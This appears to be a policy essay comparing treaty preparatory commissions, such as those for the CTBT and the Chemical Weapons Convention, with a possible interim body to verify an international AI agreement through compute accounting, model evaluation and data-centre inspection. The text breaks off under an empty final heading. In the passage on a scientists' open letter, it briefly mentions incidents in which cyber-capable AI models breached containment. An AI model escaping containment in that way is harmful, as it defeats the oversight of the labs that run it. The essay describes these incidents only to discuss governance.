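# Lessons from treaty preparatory commissions for an interim AI verification body

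## What preparatory commissions are and what an AI agreement would need checked

A preparatory commission is a temporary international body that states set up when they sign a treaty, so that the organization and procedures it needs are ready when it becomes binding. Many commissions write rules of procedure, a first budget and staff regulations, then hand them over and close. Two had the larger task of preparing inspectors, instruments and procedures before any state was obliged to comply. The commission for the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) worked in The Hague from 1993 to 1997. The commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) was set up in 1996 and is still at work in Vienna.

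An agreement on artificial intelligence would raise the same difficulty. If several governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, each would want to check that the others complied. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development before anyone could use them. An interim AI verification body would build and test methods for checking an agreement before it binds states. No AI treaty provides for such a body, so any claim about how one would perform is an inference from treaties on other subjects.

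### From signature to entry into force

A state that signs a treaty endorses the text but is not yet obliged to carry it out. That obligation comes with ratification, the formal act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding, and ratification usually has to wait for domestic politics. Many states had to pass new laws or even amend their constitutions before they could ratify the statute of the International Criminal Court (*The First and Second Sessions of the Preparatory Commission*, 2009). A treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications it requires, and it then binds only the states that have ratified it.

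The chemical weapons ban shows how long a treaty can take to enter into force even when nearly everyone is in favour. It opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. Stock, in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, counted 154 signatories by 10 December of that year, but by the end of 1993 only Fiji, Mauritius, the Seychelles and Sweden had ratified. According to the US State Department's *Article XXI Entry into Force*, the convention was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no earlier than two years after it opened for signature. It took effect on 29 April 1997, according to UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, more than four years after it opened for signature.

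But checking has to start at once. Article III of the convention, in the copy headed *Chemical weapons*, gives each state 30 days after the treaty takes effect for it to submit its declarations. So within a month, the new organisation needed people who could receive the declarations, understand them and check on site whether they were true.

The test ban needed far more hardware. Its International Monitoring System consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories, some in very remote places, that monitor for signs of a nuclear explosion. Mayhew and Höfter, in *Navigating the CTBTO*, report that the signatories created an interim organisation because they thought the verification system had to be fully operational when the treaty entered into force. Nobody can build such a network in the 180 days between the last required ratification and the treaty's first day. By July 2026, almost thirty years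 on, 307 of the 337 facilities had been certified as meeting the specifications, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* (2026). That figure is a poor guide to how long the engineering takes, because the commission has had no fixed deadline and some of the missing stations have had to wait for political agreement with the states that would host them.

### The parts of a commission

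The Vienna body has the fullest structure, and it was set up quickly. The signatories established it on 19 November 1996, it first met the next day, and its staff started work on 17 March 1997. People commonly call it the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), but it is actually the CTBTO Preparatory Commission. The CTBTO itself will exist only once the treaty is in force.

A state becomes a member by signing the treaty, as the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* explains. All signatories form the plenary, which makes the decisions. It held its 66th session in June 2026, according to News Central Asia's *Turkmenistan is participating in the 66th session of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission* (2026). Two working groups prepare the plenary's decisions. Working Group A handles budgets, staff rules and legal questions. Its meetings last two or three days, and most of those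 attending are diplomats who already live in Vienna. Working Group B handles verification. It meets for about ten days, and Mayhew and Höfter describe large delegations of technical experts travelling to attend. A smaller Advisory Group of financial specialists comments on finances. All these bodies try to decide by consensus.

The provisional technical secretariat, the commission's international staff, does the daily work under an executive secretary. In July 2025 it employed 340 people from 92 countries, 227 of them in professional posts, on an annual budget of about $139 million, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). About 80 per cent of the money since 1997 has gone to verification. The secretariat certifies stations, runs the data centre that processes their signals, and trains and equips people for inspections that nobody can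 request yet.

The chemical weapons commission, which prepared for the permanent Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), had the same basic structure, a plenary of signatories with a provisional technical secretariat under it. It began even faster, holding its first session on 8 February 1993, 26 days after the treaty opened for signature. The agenda that OPCW preserves from that day is modest. The commission was to adopt provisional rules, elect a chairman and appoint an executive secretary.

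Signing a treaty does not have to make a state a member of its preparatory commission. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, also began with a preparatory commission. The IAEA's Statute named twelve of the commission's eighteen member states, and the founding conference chose the other six.

### Five commissions compared

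| Body or treaty | Commission at work | Treaty in force | Had to build a verification system? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | From 26 October 1956; still meeting on 20 September 1957 | 1957 | No | Agency took over |
| OPCW (chemical weapons) | From 8 February 1993 to 1997 | 29 April 1997 | Yes | OPCW took over |
| CTBTO (nuclear tests) | Since 19 November 1996 | Not in force | Yes | Still at work |
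| International Criminal Court | 16 February 1999 to 12 July 2002 | 1 July 2002 | No | Court opened with its main rules and a first budget drafted |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | Set up 24 April 2024; three main sessions, April 2025 to April 2026 | 17 January 2026 | No | Some rules still in dispute; mandate runs until the first conference of parties ends |

A preparatory commission keeps working after its treaty enters into force. The IAEA's had to stay until the agency's General Conference had met and its board was in place. The IAEA's *Provisional Summary Record of the Sixty-First Meeting* (1957) shows the delegates meeting in Vienna that September, with the conference's draft rules of procedure on their agenda. The International Criminal Court's commission opened in February 1999, as the United Nations' *Preparatory Commission for International Criminal Court Begins First Session*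 (1999) reported. The Preparatory Commission for the International Criminal Court (2002) gives the dates of its tenth session as 1 to 12 July 2002, starting on the day the court's statute took effect. The United Nations' *Preparatory Commission for International Criminal Court Concludes Tenth and Final Session* (2002) shows that the commission was still working on the first budget, judges' conditions of service, and a procedure for electing judges on which delegates had not reached consensus.

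The International Criminal Court could open before it was fully set up. Four staff opened a temporary office in The Hague to keep track of complaints until permanent officials arrived in early 2003, according to European Sources Online's *International Criminal Court opens in The Hague, July 2002* (2002). An organisation that expects weapons declarations within 30 days has to be ready sooner.

The high seas agreement, which protects marine life in waters that belong to no state, entered into force before its preparatory commission had finished its work. It received its 60th ratification on 19 September 2025 and took effect 120 days later, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. When the commission held its third session two months after that, delegates still disagreed about the conference's rules of procedure, the terms of reference of its subsidiary bodies and its financial rules.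 They passed the disputed wording on to the first conference of parties, which the co-chairs want to hold in January 2027. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) describes mixed feelings in the room. The same situation would be worse for an AI agreement, because parties can settle a disputed rule at their first meeting but cannot settle there whether an untested instrument works.

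The IAEA Statute did not require the agency's preparatory commission to build an inspectorate, although it provides for inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" that they need to account for safeguarded nuclear material. The commission's tasks were to prepare the first conference, study finances and technical problems, recommend a headquarters and staff, and negotiate with the United Nations. That leaves two commissions that built verification systems, which is a small sample.

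The two treaties also require different kinds of checking. The CWC forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons. According to NTI, a research organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, it also requires each party to destroy its existing chemical weapons and production facilities, originally within ten years of entry into force. Inspectors therefore have objects to count and watch. The CTBT instead forbids a type of event, nuclear explosions of any size, in any environment and for any purpose. A network of sensors can look for these from outside a country's borders.

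### The 44 states

The difference that has mattered most for the two commissions is in their treaties' entry-into-force clauses. The CWC could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, while the CTBT takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 ratifies. The negotiators chose states that had formally taken part in the 1996 session of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where they wrote most of the treaty, and that appeared on IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. The rule is meant to include the states able to test, since a test ban would be worth little without them, but it also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from entering into force.

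Tonga ratified the test ban treaty on 7 July 2026, bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Of the 44 named states, 35 have ratified. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Under the CWC's formula, the test ban would have entered into force long ago and would now have nearly three times the ratifications it needed, but most of the states whose tests it exists to prevent would still be outside it.

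The IAEA's Statute took a middle course by requiring eighteen ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agency could not start without most of these five governments, but no single one could hold it up. Drafters of an AI agreement would likewise have to decide how many of the few states that host the largest AI developers must ratify it before it takes effect. That choice would strongly affect how long an interim body had to last.

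### What an AI body would have to check

An underground nuclear test shakes the earth for thousands of kilometres, but an AI training run happens inside a building, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that anyone could reliably find a secret data centre from outside. Because the chip supply chain is narrow, they would instead track chips from the few factories that make them to the places where they are used. They consider a demanding case, in which the United States and China must each verify that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement, and either could use the resources of a state to cheat. An interim body facing that problem would have three tasks.

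**Compute monitoring** means tracking AI chips, data centres and large computing jobs to learn who is training or running which systems. For example, suppose a company reports that its data centre will use 12 million chip-hours to train a model in June. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The site has 20,000 chips, so in 30 days it can supply 20,000 × 24 × 30, or 14.4 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm the declared 12 million, 2.4 million remain unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run if the smallest one needs 5 million. These numbers are made up, but Scher and Thiergart describe the method, which they call compute accounting.

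Three such data centres, though, would have 7.2 million unexplained chip-hours in total, enough for a forbidden run if their owner could make them work together. Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to try something like this, so they think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres as well as the largest ones.

Confirming the declared 12 million is also hard. A verifier could repeat parts of the computation in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, but Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". They see more promise in restricting the data links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections and external ones that can send out a finished model's answers but are too slow for the group to join a large training run. They concede that the size of a training run is only a proxy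 for danger, so monitors may later also have to track how existing models are refined and used.

**Evaluation** means testing an AI model for specified capabilities or behaviour. In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators might ask a model to break into a computer network built for the purpose and record how far it gets. Between rival states, the first worry is whether the model being tested is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart propose using trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved. Evaluators could then check that the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, match those in deployment, without being able to copy them. They warned in 2024, however, that existing chips might not withstand a determined state. Even if the chips were perfectly secure, the right model failing at a task would not prove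 that it lacks the ability.

**On-site inspection** means a visit by international inspectors to a site to establish whether a breach has occurred. For AI, the obvious site is a data centre. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the total with what the state declared and install cameras to check that none left the building. Under the CTBT, a state can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force, and the sole purpose is to clarify whether a forbidden explosion took place and who might be responsible. A data-centre visit would often be more routine, closer to a stocktake than an investigation, and its chip count would be the starting figure for the accounting described above.

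Physical inspection needs the least invention of the three tasks. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately if states allowed them, and that more physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. But governments and companies would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most closely guarded buildings.

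## The case for building verification before an AI agreement binds states

The argument for building verification before governments sign an AI treaty is that most of the tools they would want do not work yet, and that building them could take longer than governments stay willing to negotiate. No government is likely to limit its own AI development if it cannot tell whether a rival is keeping to the same limit. Someone should therefore start the work before any state has a duty to admit inspectors.

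### How long the tools would take

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart made rough estimates of how long dozens of methods would take to develop. These are some of them:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register AI chips and count them on site | Under a year |
| Interview AI staff and protect whistleblowers | Under a year |
| Jointly watch what enters and leaves a data centre | Under two years |
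| Tell training from other work by measures such as power use, after a brief look at the code | Under two years |
| Add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips | One to three years |
| Build an AI system that both sides trust to examine secret material | One to four years, with medium feasibility |
| Locate chips remotely by timing their replies to a signal | Two to four years |
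| Make new chips with stronger security, in large enough numbers to matter | Two to five years |

The methods that could be ready soonest rely on people and access, while most of the slower ones need new hardware. The secure processor, for example, would sit beside an AI chip and record or restrict what it does, and the enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart think that once a government makes the work a priority, minimal versions of many methods could be ready in months and sturdier ones in a few years.

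Some tools, such as the shared data centre for repeating parts of a training run, also need rival governments to work together from the start. Each side would have to be confident that no supplier of the centre's chips or memory had built in a hidden way to access the data, and Scher and Thiergart think reaching that confidence might take years of collaboration. If the United States built such a centre alone, China would have little reason to trust it. This is the best argument for making the early work international instead of leaving it to national laboratories.

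Waiting also makes verification harder. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years (100,000 ÷ 3³), and they think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000. Millions of AI chips already existed in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations. Every month's sales add to the number that inspectors would later have to find. A chip register needs no new technology, but it would have large gaps unless governments made companies report to it.

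We can only guess how long a political opening would last. Scher and Thiergart worry that governments will start building verification only after a catastrophe, when they may not have years to spare. But their report assumes worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so it cannot show that better tools would create that will.

### Access in place of technology

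Scher and Thiergart nevertheless conclude that governments could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even if they had to do it very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. To locate a chip remotely, a verifier has to send it a signal, time the reply and be sure that nobody has copied the secret key with which the chip identifies itself. An inspector in the building can check the chip's identifying number instead. States could also limit the data links between groups of chips without waiting for new chips, by installing specialised networking equipment and using cameras and visits to check that nobody had changed the connections.

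This weakens the argument from lead times, since a treaty signed next year could start with the methods at the top of the table. But a chip count shows only where the chips are, and inspectors may need to see code to learn what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think governments might come to guard that code as closely as the location of nuclear weapons. The slower technologies are valuable mainly because they would let inspectors ask for less access. A government that would never show its code to a foreign inspector might accept a sealed device that reports the answer to one agreed question about it.

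Even the simplest inspections need trained people, agreed procedures and cameras that both sides trust, so an interim body would have plenty to do even if the chip engineering fell behind.

### What people have proposed

Several proposals would start verification work early, but through institutions other than a preparatory commission. In September 2024, a group of scientists that included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao suggested creating global AI safety and verification funds. Fortune (2024) reported that governments, philanthropists and companies would pay into the funds, which would sponsor independent research on technological checks. This research would help develop verification instruments, but a body to train inspectors would still be needed.

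Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes an international AI agency that would develop safeguards first and add inspections later. National AI safety institutes would begin by testing the most advanced models, then share their data and methods. Governments would turn those methods into common standards at AI summits. Monitoring would follow, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later through trials of remote checks on chips. Data-centre audits would come last and cover only the largest sites, where auditors might check randomly chosen chips for tampering.

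This approach is attractive because each stage is useful even if the next one never happens. Belfield bases the proposal on the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. However, the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on a model inspection agreement. An AI agency that began in 2027 and kept to that pace would reach the same point in 2040. Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Its members could learn a lot by inspecting one another, but not whether China was complying with any commitments.

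The most recent call came on 13 October 2026, when about 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, published an open letter. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, so that a model under test cannot reach outside systems, and to keep a register of serious security incidents, which they think should eventually be public. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* says they want every security incident involving a containment failure to be reported to the new body.

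The body proposed in the letter would examine whether laboratories can contain their models. It differs from a preparatory commission because it has no treaty to prepare and would not check whether one state is cheating another. The signatories want to develop it in consultation with governments and technical experts, and publishing the letter gives it no legal authority, as Arab48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) points out. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree, describing some of the breaches as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Containment standards would be useful on either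 view, but the letter provides little evidence about whether governments would accept limits on AI development itself.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest to the argument from lead times. Hastings-Woodhouse imagines that the US government has taken over the development of the most advanced AI, and recommends a separate project, hosted by one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, to develop ways of verifying a future treaty. Its staff would need less stringent security clearances than the people building the AI, which would make it easier to work with other countries. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted work could produce a compelling prototype of the secure processor described above, and points to a 1988 experiment by the United States and the Soviet Union as a precedent for rivals working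 together on verification.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), they had to agree on a verification system before they could ratify it, and that took until 1990. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, write that the two sides had nonetheless observed the treaty since 1977, along with a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions.

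The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to measure the yield of a nuclear test, the energy it releases. Seismologists can estimate the yield of an underground explosion from the size of the tremor, but the same explosion produces different tremors in different rock. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued that failing to allow for this had led to overestimates of Soviet yields and false accusations of cheating.

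A simplified example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a tenfold increase in yield adds 0.75 to a tremor's magnitude and, because of differences in the rock, a Soviet test measures 0.3 higher than a Nevada test of the same yield. An analyst who used the Nevada scale for a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A legal 100-kiloton test would look like an illegal 250-kiloton one.

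The US government wanted to measure from much closer. Its preferred technique, CORRTEX, tracks the shock wave spreading from the explosion, which initially moves faster when the explosion is larger. *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* acknowledges that this is more intrusive than seismology. A 1988 text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists records that the United States insisted on using CORRTEX for every Soviet test above 50 kilotons, a third of the treaty's limit.

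In 1987 senior specialists from American and Soviet nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab* recounts that the two sides decided to run experiments to compare the accuracy of their measurement methods. The first nuclear explosion took place on 17 August 1988 at the American test site in Nevada, and the second on 14 September at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. Each country measured both explosions with its own shock-wave equipment. The measurements also gave each side a better basis for interpreting tremors from the other's test site.

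The verification talks began in 1982 and ended in 1990 with new procedures. Van der Vink and Paine say the negotiations also changed attitudes about Soviet compliance and set useful precedents for further limits on testing. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, just over two years after the second explosion.

Two hostile states let each other's weapons scientists measure nuclear tests on their own soil, under a treaty that neither had ratified. That is good evidence that joint technical work can come before a binding obligation. It is weaker evidence for a preparatory commission, because the two governments arranged the experiment between themselves and used laboratories they already had. The treaty they had signed also set a numerical limit. The United States and China could try something similar by each running an agreed computation while the other's instruments estimated its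 size, but they have no agreed limit to compare the result with.

### Whether verification brings agreement

The weakest step in the case for starting early is the claim that governments will agree to limits once they can check them. Scher and Thiergart say that effective verification could help bring about agreements, as it has before. They cite Toivanen's *The Significance of Strategic Foresight in Verification Technologies* (2017), which studies the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and argues that verification technologies can be tools of both statecraft and monitoring. The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and was the first US treaty to let each side's inspectors onto the other's territory.

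But both the INF Treaty and the 1988 experiment came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and relations began to thaw. The James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of that thaw. A Carnegie Endowment retrospective (2007) opens with a passage saying that progress in arms control brings lasting benefit only if it is accompanied by progress on other disputes, such as human rights and regional conflicts. On this account, political relations improved first, and verification then helped the two governments finish what they had started.

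States also sign agreements they cannot check. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the test limit in 1974 and observed it for years while they argued about measurement. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without an inspectorate. Belfield notes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against adding a verification protocol because it feared losing trade secrets. The nuclear test ban, by contrast, has a nearly complete monitoring network but is still not in force.

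There are signs that the lack of verification is a real obstacle for AI. Fortune (2026) reported in July experts' view that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals, and that the laboratories want a government-backed way to verify that everyone is slowing down. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,250 AI researchers, warned that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of progress across the leading developers, according to Information Age. Still, a company or a government can easily say that it would slow down if only someone could check the others. Offering to start with chip counts would partly test whether they mean it, although a government might also refuse for fear of exposing its secrets.

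A more modest case for early work can still hold. Verification can be worth having when a political opening arrives, even if it didn't cause the opening. The US government had been pressing for shock-wave measurement since 1983, so the technique was available when the thaw began. If the specialists who met in Geneva in 1987 had needed another five years to develop it, they would have finished in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

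## The case for other routes: national institutes, direct US-China checks, or a treaty body at once

Governments could do much of this early work without a preparatory commission. National institutes already test AI models, and the US and China could check each other directly, as the US and the Soviet Union did in 1988. Some researchers instead want states to create a working verification body as soon as they agree on limits. The US government opposes international regulation of AI.

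### National institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, is the best-funded government body of its kind. It tests the most advanced models, often before their release, to learn what they can do and how people might misuse them. It already has the staff and working relationships with companies that a new international organisation would have to build from nothing. On a visit to the United Nations in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the institute take a leading part in AI regulation and safety, and presented the British as "honest brokers" between other nations, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

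The institutes also work together. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which they renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. In the network's first joint test, American, British and Singaporean evaluators ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 model and compared results. Two governments that test the same model and get different results will struggle to agree on whether it breaks a rule. Exercises like this are therefore good preparation for an agreement, though China was not among the network's founders.

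The British institute's access to new models turned out to depend on the US government. During Burnham's visit, a British official confirmed that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them. Business Standard reported that the administration wanted to be sure the models were secure before partners received them.

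It soon reversed its position. A Reuters report, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026), relayed the Telegraph's 11 October story that American developers could again give Britain early access. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the change the next day. Pressed by a reporter on how long it would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

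The block lasted only a few weeks, but it happened between close allies. China would have little reason to trust British test results if Washington could decide which models the British saw. An interim body would have the same problem unless its members promised access in writing. Even a perfect test of the model a company hands over cannot show how many chips the company has, or whether it is training a second model elsewhere. National institutes could therefore do much of the evaluation, but another body would have to do most of the compute monitoring and inspection.

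### Direct checks between the United States and China

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, and each government mainly wants to know what the other is doing. If they checked each other directly, they would not have to negotiate with dozens of other states. Each would also have to reveal its secrets to only one foreign government, though that is the government it most wants to keep them from. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former American officials thought safety talks would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

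The United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. At a summit in Washington that September, they established the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. It is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using it.

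China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Trump and Xi seemed to want somewhat different things from it. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said in Washington that AI development should always be under human control.

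In October, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents with their models. This may make the channel more useful, because Washington should at least have information to pass on.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would be or when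 the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Officials expected the presidents to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

So far neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other check anything. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard in any case, because an attack looks much the same from outside whether a person or a machine ordered it.

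The exchange on testing methods is more promising. If the joint guardrails included a number, AI specialists could also have an agreed limit to measure against, as the American and Soviet scientists did in 1988.

Relations could also worsen before the work was finished. On 16 November, two days before the Shenzhen summit opened, the US Commerce Department placed new restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A dialogue between two governments has no staff of its own to continue the work if relations break down. The CTBTO Preparatory Commission has its own staff, and it kept working after Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban treaty in 2023.

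### A working verifier from the start

An agreement between two states would leave all the others free to continue. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the next closest competitor would likely catch up in a couple of years. Scher also co-wrote the 2024 study of verification methods. The group wants the United States and China to lead a coalition that prevents the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which could take decades.

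An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states could join later. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. While the council had only two members, neither could outvote the other. Scher and colleagues want to limit the number of states that must approve changes, so that the coalition can adapt its rules quickly. The United States and China would also continue their own intelligence gathering, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone to know what the other was doing.

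Under the draft, the coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would cover training at a scale companies have already reached. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

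A rough calculation shows why the chip limit is so low. Suppose each H100 performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Sixteen would perform 8 × 10¹⁵ per second and need about 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or four years, to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would reach 10²² in about two weeks. The limit would therefore make a banned run on one small cluster very slow, but it would do much less to prevent a smaller run without approval.

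Scher and colleagues want to move quickly because they worry that AI may accelerate AI research and that the chip supply chain will no longer run through a few chokepoints. If they are right, a long preparatory phase would be harmful. An AI treaty might take four years to enter into force, about as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention did. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, as in the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cited, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP could by then produce a model that would have needed 10²⁴ FLOP at signature (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴). Developers could then train almost all the models the drafters had meant to ban without exceeding the treaty's compute limit.

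However, this is mainly an argument against leaving AI development unrestricted during preparation. States could observe the limit before ratifying it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their limit on nuclear tests. Meanwhile, an interim body could get its inspectors ready.

The draft agreement would need considerable preparation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist, and they include a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. Inspectors would start with ongoing physical access to the chips while the coalition worked on tamper-resistant controls built into them, which would later allow fewer inspections. This order is sensible, but if nobody trained the first inspectors until leaders were ready to sign, the verifier would legally exist before it could check much.

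### No international body

Trump has called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme". In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology, VOA reported. He has argued that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China win the AI race.

His administration's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported, and has four layers of control:

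- The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and tries to prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks whether those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

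The companies also promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. For now there is no common auditor or agreed testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass quite different audits.

The accord may well make the companies safer, and it would give auditors experience that an international inspectorate could use. But all six companies are American, and the auditors report to the companies' own boards. A Chinese official could not learn from such a report how large an American training run had been. The accord is a reasonable alternative to an international safety regulator, but it cannot replace a body that checks whether states keep their promises to one another.

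The administration's position is also shifting. Since September it has restored Britain's access to new models, required companies to report security incidents and announced the joint guardrails with China. Trump may object less to a deal he can make with Xi than to a permanent organisation with rules for everyone, although a deal with real limits would still need someone to check compliance.

Others object to the precedents. Proposals for an international AI inspectorate often borrow from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from that history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies play a large part in developing it, and that it changes quickly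 and unpredictably. People also disagree much more about the dangers of AI than about those of nuclear weapons.

Hatz defends the comparison because the differences and failures can also teach us something. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance and rejected it. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it preserves one country's lead. China might well see a freeze on AI development as unfair if American companies were ahead at the time.

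These objections weaken some lessons from preparatory commissions more than others. How quickly a commission can hire staff, or what it does when a member stops paying, depends little on which weapon the treaty covers. The lessons about monitoring from a distance are much less likely to apply to AI.

The chemical weapons ban is a closer match in one respect, because its inspectors also visit private factories that make ordinary products. But a nerve agent's chemical structure doesn't change, whereas AI developers keep changing how they train their models.

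### Where the views conflict

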